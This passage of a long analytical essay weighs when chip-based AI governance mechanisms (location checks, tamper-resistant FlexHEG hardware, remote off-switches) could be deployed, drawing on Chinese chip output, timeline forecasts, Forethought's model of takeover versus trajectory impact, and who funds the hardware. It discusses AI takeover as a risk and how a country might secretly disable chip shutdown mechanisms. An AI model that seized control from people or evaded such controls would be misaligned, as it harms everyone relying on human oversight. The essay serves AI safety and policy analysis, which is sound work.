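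The replies also carry over imperfectly. Export controls can work within two years because officials only have to block the sale of an existing product, whereas a new hardware mechanism has to be developed first. The middle period therefore starts around 2028 for location checks but not until the early or mid-2030s for tamper-resistant chips. If it ends around 2035, when China may have caught up, very little of it is left for the slower mechanisms. Each of the three forecasts above gives only about a 15–20% chance that AI arrives in 2031–2035.

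### What governments could do with more time

Elections are the simplest reason to expect chip policy to become easier. Suppose that each two-year Congress has a 10% chance of requiring a certain mechanism, and that the mechanism takes four years to spread after the law passes. If transformative AI arrives in January 2031, Congress would have to act by January 2027, so there is no time left. If AI arrives in January 2037, three new Congresses can act early enough, and the chance that at least one does is:

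1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

New governments can also undo what earlier ones did. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report very large training runs. As Ansari recounts, another order revoked it in January 2025. A law is harder to reverse than an order, but a mechanism that takes ten years to spread will probably have to survive at least two changes of president or Congress. The 27% is therefore too high for any policy that a later government might drop.

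More time would also let engineers produce the standards that regulators need. For example, data centres already measure their power use, and a large training run draws power in a distinctive pattern that could be used to detect it. But Ansari found no published study of how often this method mistakes other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training, and a regulator could hardly punish a company on evidence with an unknown error rate. Researchers could measure that rate in much less than a decade. Solvable technical problems like this one are a better reason to expect progress than a general hope that politics will improve.

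Incidents could also make chip policy easier to win. The smuggling scandal of November 2026 weakened Nvidia's opposition to chip tracking within weeks. If AI arrives later, there is more time for other scandals, accidents or near misses to change minds. But some of these incidents might have nothing to do with chips, and governments might respond with rules that don't cover hardware.

International negotiation is the slowest of these processes. The nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has serious gaps. The forum post *alesziegler's quick takes* gives another reason why a deal between the United States and China might have to wait. China's leaders are unlikely to accept a permanently inferior position in AI, partly because the official history of the People's Republic is about never again being weak enough for foreign powers to exploit. The United States would find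 it hard to give up a large lead. The two sides might therefore agree to equal limits only when their capabilities are closer, and the post suggests that the nuclear treaties of the Cold War may have followed this pattern.

alesziegler concludes that chip controls make a deal less likely, since they antagonise China and enlarge the lead that America would have to surrender. That is a reasonable worry about export bans, and about location checks that the United States puts only on chips it sells abroad. It is weaker against a mechanism that both countries install, because that mechanism would hold them to the same limit. But the two kinds of policy may be hard to separate in practice. If China first encounters on-chip governance as an American tool for tracking smugglers, it may be less willing to accept a version designed for a treaty.

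### Whether a crisis could make early policy easier

A(t) could also be high on short timelines. If AI is improving fast enough to transform the world by 2029, governments will probably see alarming things before then, and frightened governments can act quickly. The Nvidia scandal, which was far smaller than the emergencies that people with short timelines expect, led to a new export rule within days.

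However, an emergency that shortens a two-year argument in Congress to a week can't speed up the development of secure hardware as much. A government in a hurry can only order measures that already exist. It could send inspectors to data centres, demand a list of every large cluster, or tell cloud companies to cut off certain customers. It could also scan cloud workloads for signs of AI training. Ansari cites software that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who is trying to hide their training.

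Crises therefore help mechanisms that can be deployed quickly more than slower ones, and they strengthen the case for doing some engineering in advance. A tested design that no government wants in 2027 could suddenly become useful in 2029 if it works on chips already in data centres.

A crisis could also make governments less cautious. Campos worried that warning the public about AGI would persuade governments to join the race, because it is hard to explain why the technology is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful. A government that believes its rival is a year from superintelligence might remove restrictions on its own companies instead of adding them. It isn't clear which reaction is more likely, so estimates of A(t) for short timelines should span a wide range.

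### The closing window of concentrated supply

Ansari makes the main argument that waiting has a downside. Export controls, chip registers and compulsory mechanisms all depend on a few companies making the world's most advanced chips, and China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies. The mechanisms that a treaty would need may not be widespread until the early or mid-2030s, and Ansari thinks governments may lose the leverage this concentration gives them over a similar period. Governments could then have a well-designed mechanism but no way to get it onto enough chips.

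He doesn't say exactly when that would happen, and the sources he reviewed disagree. One describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in important areas, while another reports domestic chips close to recent Western designs. He also cites a mathematical model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation. Compulsory off-switches could have the same effect if they convinced China, or other buyers, that American chips were unsafe to rely on.

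Evidence from 2026 suggests that the opportunity for effective chip policy is shrinking slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

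Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The shortage is already affecting customers. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei raised the price of one version of the Ascend 950 by 60%, and leading Chinese developers still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips.

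SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic picture of China's production. It estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's AI processors, SMIC could make tens of millions of them a year. The supply of processors therefore doesn't limit China's AI chip output, which could rise quickly once China makes enough memory.

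Even so, more memory alone wouldn't close the gap. Epoch AI found that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, because each of its chips is so much weaker. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output reaches the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip built that way isn't due until 2030.

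These percentages are reassuring for someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, but much less so for someone who wants a treaty against dangerous training runs, because the treaty depends, as with old chips, on the absolute amount of compute left outside it. Huawei might produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is not far below the total that the world's chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Even its 2026 output would be enough, on paper, for eight clusters equivalent to 100,000 H100s each. In practice, Huawei's chips are harder to use. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers and couldn't complete a run. But that is a software problem that Chinese developers have a strong incentive to fix.

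China also has a stock of chips that a rule on new American ones wouldn't affect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the researchers are confident only that the figure is accurate within a factor of ten. New American chips may also no longer be reaching China legally in large numbers. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Rules on new American chips cover only the chips that are sold, so the more completely the United States keeps its chips out of China, the less it can learn from them about what happens there.

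If AI arrives later, strict rules on chip sales to countries other than China may also be harder to win. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei has few chips to spare while it can't meet demand at home. If it could export in large numbers in the early 2030s, a country that disliked American licensing would have an alternative, and the United States would have to weigh any strict rule against the sales it would lose.

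That would also give American chip companies a stronger argument against new rules. But their lobbying power can shrink as well as grow. Nvidia helped defeat one chip bill in 2025 and lost much of its influence the following November. A company shut out of the Chinese market might even support a mechanism if governments let it sell there in return.

Finally, training may become harder to detect. Ansari cites research suggesting that developers can spread large-scale training across many sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. In one such project, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. He thinks large training runs could stop being physically conspicuous within a decade if these methods keep improving. This would reduce V(t), the value of having a mechanism in force, even if every chip had one.

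### Why the value may peak

Coverage can rise and then fall if the mechanism spreads through allied chips while other countries make more of their own. Two shares determine it:

coverage = share of allied compute with the mechanism × allied share of the world's compute

Suppose that every allied chip has the mechanism from the start of 2032 and that the stock of allied compute doubles each year. Chips from outside the agreement make up 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2032. The table shows what happens if that share then grows by either 8 or 2 percentage points a year. These numbers are invented to show the shape of the curve.

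| End of year | Allied compute with the mechanism | World coverage if outsiders gain 8 points a year | World coverage if outsiders gain 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 2033 | 75% | 62% | 66% |
| 2034 | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| 2035 | 94% | 62% | 79% |
| 2036 | 97% | 56% | 79% |
| 2040 | Almost 100% | 26% | 74% |

With fast catch-up, coverage peaks at the end of 2034 and falls by more than half over the next six years, while with slow catch-up it peaks around 2036 and then hardly declines. Epoch AI's estimates are closer to the slow case up to 2030, but they provide little information about the following decade, when China may have its own lithography machines. A(t) can move the peak later, because each new Congress is another chance to pass a law. But it can't raise the value indefinitely, because a law passed in 2040 would cover less of the world's compute than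 the same law passed in 2032.

The decline assumes that chipmakers outside the alliance never adopt the mechanism. If China agreed by treaty to install it on Huawei's chips, coverage could keep rising after Chinese chipmaking caught up, and more years for negotiation would help. Chip governance could then be valuable even if AI arrives in the 2040s. If the United States and its allies impose the rules alone, most of the value of slow mechanisms would come from cases where AI arrives in the 2030s.

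## Forethought's estimate of impact under short and long timelines

The good a chip mechanism would do once in force, V(t), depends partly on the value of the future if AI arrives at each date. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimate this value in their January 2026 research note for Forethought. They find that preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth most if advanced AI arrives around 2035 and less if it arrives in 2027 or 2045. Most of their numbers are guesses. Their method is more useful than the numbers because it separates the chance that people stay in control from the value of the future they would then have.

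### The three scenarios

MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which companies fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They call these short, medium and long timelines, although both later dates fall after 2030.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI, with no binding international agreements about it. Software improvements then drive very fast progress, so one company or government might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too large for anyone else to resist. By 2035, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

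AI progress after automation is probably slower in the later scenarios. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. These processes run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones earlier. Late automation also suggests that improvements are hard to find, which would slow progress afterwards too. Slower progress gives institutions more warning of problems and more time to solve them with the help of AI that people still control.

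### Two kinds of impact

An effort can have takeover impact, by making an AI takeover less likely, or trajectory impact, by making the future better if no takeover happens. Preventing an AI-assisted coup is an example of trajectory impact. A footnote to Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives a formula that adds the two together:

gain from an effort = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

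P is the chance of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the effort and 1 means with it. K runs from 0, the value of the future after a takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future.

The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. Each depends on a factor that the effort doesn't change. Reducing takeover risk does little good if a future without takeover is likely to be a dictatorship, and preventing a dictatorship does little good if AI takes over anyway. MacAskill and Taylor think people arguing about timelines usually consider how much risk can be removed at each date but overlook the value of K₀.

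### What the future is worth at each date

To estimate K₀, Forethought assumes that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one. It then lists four hurdles that civilisation must clear in the next century or so.

The first hurdle is extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources. The second is a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. Enough of the people with influence must also have values that would lead to good outcomes after careful reflection. Finally, society must not lock in its values too early or let AI-generated ideas corrupt them, and people who want different things must be able to strike bargains.

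The table gives Taylor's estimates first and MacAskill's second. Each percentage assumes that there is no AI takeover and that civilisation has cleared the hurdles in the rows above.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
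| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The last row is the product of the four above it. MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks good enough values may be rare, but only the ratios matter for comparing dates. Taylor's figure for 2035 is 1.29 times her figure for 2027, and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his. The note rounds these to a future worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Taylor's figure for 2045 is 1.93 times her figure for 2035, and MacAskill's is 1.58 times his, which the note summarises as 55–90% more.

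The upper end of that second range seems to be miscalculated. Taylor's four percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would make her 2035 future worth about 75% more than her 2045 one instead of 93% more. MacAskill's percentages give about 62%. The correction narrows the range, but the 2035 future is still worth more.

Taylor's reasoning about concentration of power shows how the estimates work. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive advantage and puts the risk of a coup in that case at 22%. She gives China a 10% chance, and thinks a Chinese victory would lead to extreme concentration about half the time:

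0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 24%

For 2045, her chance of an American advantage falls to 35%, with a 7% coup risk, while the chance of a Chinese advantage rises to 50%. The total is about 27%, close to the 25% implied by the table. The overall danger hardly changes between the two dates, but its main source shifts from an American coup to Chinese dominance.

MacAskill and Taylor say these two dangers are the main reasons why the future is worth less in the 2027 and 2045 scenarios. However, the row for extreme concentration has only a small direct effect, adding 5% to Taylor's total and 8% to MacAskill's between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios. The last two hurdles add 14% and 10% for Taylor, and 22% and 21% for MacAskill. Concentrated power affects those hurdles too, since a future controlled by 100 people would clear the first hurdle but probably contain fewer people with good values. But the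 estimates for these two hurdles are also the least supported. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels especially unsure about the last one.

Taylor and MacAskill have different reasons for the drop after 2035. Most of Taylor's drop comes from reflection, because she worries that AI will gradually change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Most of MacAskill's comes from the values of whoever is in charge, because he thinks power is much more likely to end up in very few hands if China wins. Anyone who expects a Chinese-led future to be about as good as an American-led one would therefore reject most of MacAskill's reason for preferring 2035 to 2045, but less of Taylor's.

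Neither author has much confidence in the ranking. Before doing the exercise, they thought the future would probably be most valuable on longer timelines, because a very early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds largely because China's influence mattered more than they had realised. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They regard the need to include K₀ as their main finding.

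### Comparing reductions in risk

Suppose a project would reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's figures, the gain is:

0.01 × 0.068 = 0.00068

To gain as much in the 2027 scenario, where the future is worth 0.044, the project would have to reduce the risk by about 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points using Taylor's figures. In the note's example, which uses the higher figure, someone who could remove 1 point of risk in 2035 but more than 1.5 points in 2027 has more leverage in the 2027 scenario.

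Leverage doesn't account for how likely each scenario is. For someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, the reduction needed in the 2027 scenario halves to about 0.65–0.77 points. A strong view about which scenario is more likely can therefore easily outweigh a 30–50% difference in the value of the future.

### Why direct work and funding point to different dates

MacAskill and Taylor conclude that efforts against AI takeover have the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, or about 2028 to 2036 counting from the note's publication. Direct work (research and policy work that people do themselves) has the most leverage at the short end of that range, and money has the most at the long end.

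Experienced researchers and policymakers can start work at once. If AI arrives soon, few others will be working on the problem and the risk is probably higher, so there is more risk for them to reduce. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that such people could reduce risk by at least 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, which would make up for the future being less valuable in the 2027 scenario.

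Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety by the end of 2027, because new organisations take time to build and new researchers take time to train. By 2035, there may be AI workers as capable as human researchers but still under human control. A funder could then hire as many as it could afford, all equally skilled, without recruiting them one by one.

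The money could also grow. Forethought puts past growth in the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the funding for AI safety, at 10–25% a year. The upper figure is based on money donors committed between 2015 and 2021, excluding funds from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Over the eight years between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, growth of 10% a year would about double the movement's resources, and growth of 25% would multiply them by about six. Impact would probably grow less than resources, because governments and other donors are also likely to spend more by then and fund the best opportunities.

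For trajectory impact, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour timelines longer than 10 years. They expect takeover to be less likely by then, so an improved future has a better chance of happening. But they think AI that arrives early might be safer in one respect, because today's systems learn from human writing and so absorb a good deal about human values, which a later kind of AI might not. They are also unsure how much anyone could improve the future later. People working on AI safety would understand the problems better, but would probably have less influence if governments had taken over the leading projects or the most advanced work had moved to China.

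### Reasons to focus on earlier dates

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney sets out the general arguments on both sides and thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are somewhat stronger. One reason is that if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had a chance to work on safety, so each of them matters more. Another is that it is easier to prepare for AI that resembles today's systems and comes from existing companies than for AI built in some unknown way in the 2040s. Delaney also argues that people can switch from short-timeline plans to longer ones more easily than the reverse, with exceptions for work that can't be rushed.

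His other main argument for focusing on shorter timelines is that most of the total risk could come from them. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well may still worry about it arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready. If they mainly want to prevent a catastrophe, they should then concentrate on early dates. But someone who thinks AI will very probably end in disaster may draw the opposite conclusion, because an early arrival might be nearly hopeless and the best chance of making a difference would be in worlds with more time.

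Both conclusions can follow from the same model. Delaney refers to a logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve on which effort changes the outcome most when success and failure are about equally likely. If p is the risk of takeover without an effort, then a small effort of fixed size reduces the risk by an amount proportional to:

p × (1 − p)

An optimist might put the risk at 30% if AI arrives early and 3% if it arrives late. The formula gives 0.21 for the early date and about 0.03 for the late one, so the same effort does seven times as much good if AI arrives early. A pessimist who puts the risks at 99% and 80% gets about 0.01 and 0.16, so the effort does 16 times as much good if AI arrives late. These percentages are invented, but they show that two people who agree about when AI will arrive can still disagree strongly about which dates to prepare for.

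Delaney gives other reasons to plan for longer timelines. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some projects, perhaps including certain international agreements, require many steps in sequence. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may also do better to plan for a later government. On balance, he suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast and around 2033 on Ord's.

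*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), an essay in the newsletter of the large AI safety funder Coefficient Giving, gives early dates much more weight than Forethought does. It argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since many may come before or after any particular milestone. The essay starts with estimates from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Compared with work aimed at 2029–2036, it then counts work aimed at earlier years as three times as effective and work aimed at later years as only a third as effective.

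| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The essay applies the figures to a master's degree that would take up 2027 and 2028 and then make someone 40% more effective until 2036. Taking the degree is slightly better than skipping it if the multipliers are left out, but clearly worse if they are included, because the student misses the two years in which an extra worker matters most.

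The multipliers are poorly supported. tlevin adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey, and writes that they may be totally wrong. The reasons given for them, neglectedness and tractability, concern how much people can change and leave out how good the resulting future would be. If the threefold figure measures only reductions in risk, dividing it by Forethought's 1.3–1.5 makes early work about twice as valuable as later work, rather than three times.

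In the discussion of Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines, an AI safety researcher also argued for focusing on early dates, because work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI arrives later, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives early. A reader doubted that short-timeline work was harmless, because AI companies have used the prospect of imminent AI to justify advancing the technology themselves. Someone else replied that the companies would advance it whatever reasons they gave.

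The counterargument the researcher had most sympathy for was that much of the work should aim to improve the future after people have avoided takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He didn't agree with either claim, though he was very uncertain. The second claim is Forethought's tentative position on trajectory impact.

A commenter on *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of the Forethought note, thought the field gives medium and long timelines too little attention, perhaps because of social biases. Delaney was less sure how the field divides its effort and suggested that somebody measure it. One of Delaney's readers complained that lists of general considerations don't tell people what to work on, and asked for a table rating specific projects, including compute governance, under each timeline.

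### Applying the estimate to chip mechanisms

MacAskill and Taylor don't discuss hardware-enabled mechanisms, so applying their analysis to these mechanisms is an inference. How the analysis applies depends first on what the mechanism is for. If two countries used chips to verify that neither was training a more powerful AI, the main benefit would be a lower risk of takeover. If chips stopped one company or government from secretly gathering most of the world's compute, the main benefit would be a better distribution of power afterwards.

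The two uses point to different dates. For preventing takeover, Forethought favours focusing on scenarios where AI arrives between about 2028 and 2036, and on the later part of that range for work that needs a lot of money. Tamper-resistant hardware is expensive to develop, and published lead times would put it in wide use between the end of 2029 and the end of 2038. This overlaps fairly well with the dates for which Forethought thinks funding against takeover does the most good. Advising the US Commerce Department on the location rule it may have to write in 2027 is direct work and fits the early end of Forethought's range.

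For the distribution of power, the same analysis favours arrival after about 2036. Even the slower mechanisms might be ready by then, but there might also be a large supply of Chinese chips not covered by allied rules. In that case, a mechanism meant to keep power widely shared would need China's agreement, and these are the scenarios in which MacAskill and Taylor worry most about Chinese dominance.

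A mechanism can also help with one goal while harming the other. Suppose that chips with off-switches raise the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 82% in the 2035 scenario, but leave one government in control of the switches, which reduces the value of the future from Taylor's 0.27 to 0.26. The formula gives:

0.02 × 0.27 + 0.82 × (0.26 − 0.27) ≈ −0.003

The mechanism does more harm than good, even though it makes takeover less likely. If several governments shared control and the value stayed at 0.27, the gain would be about 0.005. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why V(t) depends on both who holds the licence keys and how secure the chips are.

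The general arguments for early dates mostly count against slow mechanisms, because hardware that arrives in 2034 can't reduce a risk that peaks in 2028. The optimist in the earlier example, who thinks most of the danger lies in an early arrival, therefore has little reason to fund tamper-resistant chips to prevent takeover. The pessimist has more reason, provided that later worlds really do have better odds. tlevin's multipliers affect the calculation in another way. They describe how much good people can do in general, and a mechanism that doesn't exist yet does none, however neglected the problem is. Their main effect is to raise K in the formula for expected value, the cost of chip governance, because the same people and money could be doing something more useful before 2029. (That K is separate from Forethought's, which stands for the value of the future.)

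A verified halt could also change the timeline. In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought's July 2026 response, explains that each country puts its data centres within the other's reach and uses chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages. A country that breaks the deal stops receiving the messages and loses its data centres.

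Forethought's estimated 30–50% gain from moving AI from 2027 to 2035 does not fully apply to such a halt. MacAskill and Taylor value the later scenario more partly because they expect slower progress once AI arrives. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, software progress stops while the stock of chips keeps growing, to about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An intelligence explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

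Forethought has other doubts about the plan. A country preparing to cheat might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism on its chips, which tamper resistance is meant to prevent. Its rival would also have to be willing to respond, knowing that it would probably lose its own data centres. And the plan would help China nearly catch up with the United States, so if it failed, China would have a better chance of winning the race that followed. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce takeover risk much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance.

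The danger from a larger stock of chips depends on how risky AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up adds little danger. If the risk would otherwise be only 10%, because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, the extra chips could increase it greatly. Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres first and allowing slow progress in software. That would also help the chip mechanisms, since governments would have fewer unprotected chips to find and retrofit.

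## Who funds hardware mechanisms, and why people with short timelines disagree

The clearest record of spending on tamper-resistant chip mechanisms is a $4.1 million grant round from late 2024, less than 1% of the cost of designing a leading AI chip. The funders thought the work was urgent, but there has been little public progress on the hardware since, and several forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner. Someone who expects it by 2030 might conclude that more money would come too late. Others with similar timelines want much more work on verification because they hope for an agreement to slow or halt AI development.

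### The 2024 FlexHEG round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds, mostly with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2024 it ran one solely for FlexHEG, the design that seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a processor that checks the chip's work. SFF's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $2.7 million from Tallinn, $0.4 million from the donor Blake Borgeson, and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. FLI's *2024 Grants* confirms that FLI took part.

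| Recipient | Recommended amount | Main funder |
|---|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 | Tallinn |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | Tallinn |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | FLI |
| Tamper Sec | $461,000 | Tallinn |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | FLI |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | FLI |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | $29,000 | FLI |
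| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | FLI |

SFF recommended about three-quarters of the money for three companies, Earendil, Amodo Design and Tamper Sec, and warned that some grants might fall through. Applications closed in October 2024 and SFF expected to award the grants by the end of December, which fits the November date one forecaster gives for the funding.

In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said it wanted documented prototypes within 12 months and offered to pay extra for faster work because of its "time-sensitivity". SFF thought severe misuse of AI, for example in bioterrorism, was plausible within a few years. But it gave no date or probability for transformative AI in either the announcement or the list of grants.

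Based on public information, SFF seems to have missed its 12-month goal. The forecaster who reviewed the field in early 2026 found that the work had stalled. This is only weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve, since $4.1 million is very little for a hardware programme.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave less prominence to hardware in later rounds. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.33 million in grants, and its published list, which covers most of them, includes none of the three companies. It recommends $2.035 million for the AI Futures Project and $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Most of MIRI's money depended on matching gifts from other donors. Together, the two recommendations nearly equal the whole FlexHEG round.

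That doesn't show that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had turned against hardware. The companies may not have applied, and the list includes the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where FlexHEG's Onni Aarne worked in 2024. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million. It chose climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement for its special rounds, so a hardware project would have had to compete in the main round.

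### Other money

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, was the clearest about why timing mattered. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million in total and closed in June 2025. Longview preferred firmware updates and retrofits that could be in use within one to five years. Because it expected AI to advance soon, it wrote that "solutions must be deployable in the next few years".

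Longview's priorities included location checks accurate to 100–500 km, licences that work on current Nvidia chips, and sensors that estimate what a chip is doing from its power use. It also wanted devices that limit how fast data can leave a server, to stop thieves from copying a trained model. Longview was also considering spending $2–10 million to start an organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years.

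These were planned sums, not grants already made. Longview directed more than $50 million across all its causes in 2025, so even $10 million for hardware would have been less than a fifth of that.

The forecaster reports that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also supported FlexHEG, but gives neither an amount nor ARIA's reasons. The FlexHEG interim report lists ARIA as the affiliation of two of its four authors, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple.

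Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommended $50,532 in September 2022 for a workshop on compute strategy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the database Longterm Wiki (2026). The grant paid for discussion rather than building anything, and we can't infer the funder's overall view of chip hardware from one small grant. The essay by tlevin in the funder's newsletter is about career choices and doesn't explain the grant.

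Companies mainly pay for features their customers want, such as protection for confidential data and Nvidia's chip-tracking tool. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in August 2026 that verification for international agreements was too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. IFP said that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and that no organisation had a mandate to make sure the technology would be ready if governments needed it soon.

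IFP recommended research programmes at two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It also proposed a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists that would run prize competitions and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Although these proposals were not budgets, IFP's cost figures show how small the 2024 round was. An ideal cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars by itself.

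### Why a large funder can hedge

Diminishing returns give even a risk-neutral funder a reason to hedge. The first million dollars for the most urgent work may fund an excellent team, while the fiftieth million may go to a project that adds little. At some point, the next dollar is better spent on a less likely scenario where nobody has funded the obvious projects. SFF's evaluators apply a similar logic when they estimate how the value of extra money falls as each applicant receives more.

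A simple model assumes that each doubling of spending on a kind of work adds the same amount of good. The best share of the budget for long-timeline work is then:

long-timeline share = (p_L × a_L) ÷ (p_S × a_S + p_L × a_L)

Here p is the probability of long (L) or short (S) timelines, and a is the good that each doubling of spending does if that timeline is correct. Suppose a funder gives short timelines a 70% chance and thinks doubling spending on slow hardware would do one-third as much good if timelines are long as doubling spending on urgent work would do if they are short. The weights are 0.7 for urgent work and 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1 for slow hardware, so slow hardware gets 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%, of the budget.

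For a funder with $100 million, that is $12.5 million, enough to start the FlexHEG organisation Longview had in mind. For a funder with $10 million, it is $1.25 million, below the bottom of Longview's range. The smaller funder might do better to leave hardware to someone else, even if both funders hold the same beliefs. A researcher choosing a job has even less room to divide their effort. These numbers are invented, but they show why budget size matters as well as the timeline.

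Campos, whose 2022 essay compared strategies for early and late AGI, agreed with this division between funders and individuals. He had fairly short timelines but wanted funders to hedge for long ones. His example was AI safety work in China, not chips.

Campos's critic warned against "plays for variance", risky bets that look good only to someone who is overconfident about an early date. The critic thought the gains from these bets if AI arrives soon don't make up for the damage they do if it doesn't. Campos disagreed, and thought funders were too cautious. He argued that if AGI will arrive before 2030, a funder should back an important new organisation even if its founders are good but not ideal, but that if it will arrive later, waiting a couple of years for better founders is probably best.

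That last piece of advice doesn't suit hardware projects that need 6 to 12 years, because they can't easily lose two years even if AI arrives in the late 2030s. The critic's warning applies more to mechanisms that can be built quickly, because a government that rushes a weak one into law may delay a better one.

### The case that hardware will come too late

The simplest response to short timelines is not to fund chip hardware at all. The reader who told Campos that hardware mechanisms are a poor fit for early AGI came close to this position, but didn't recommend that funders stop.

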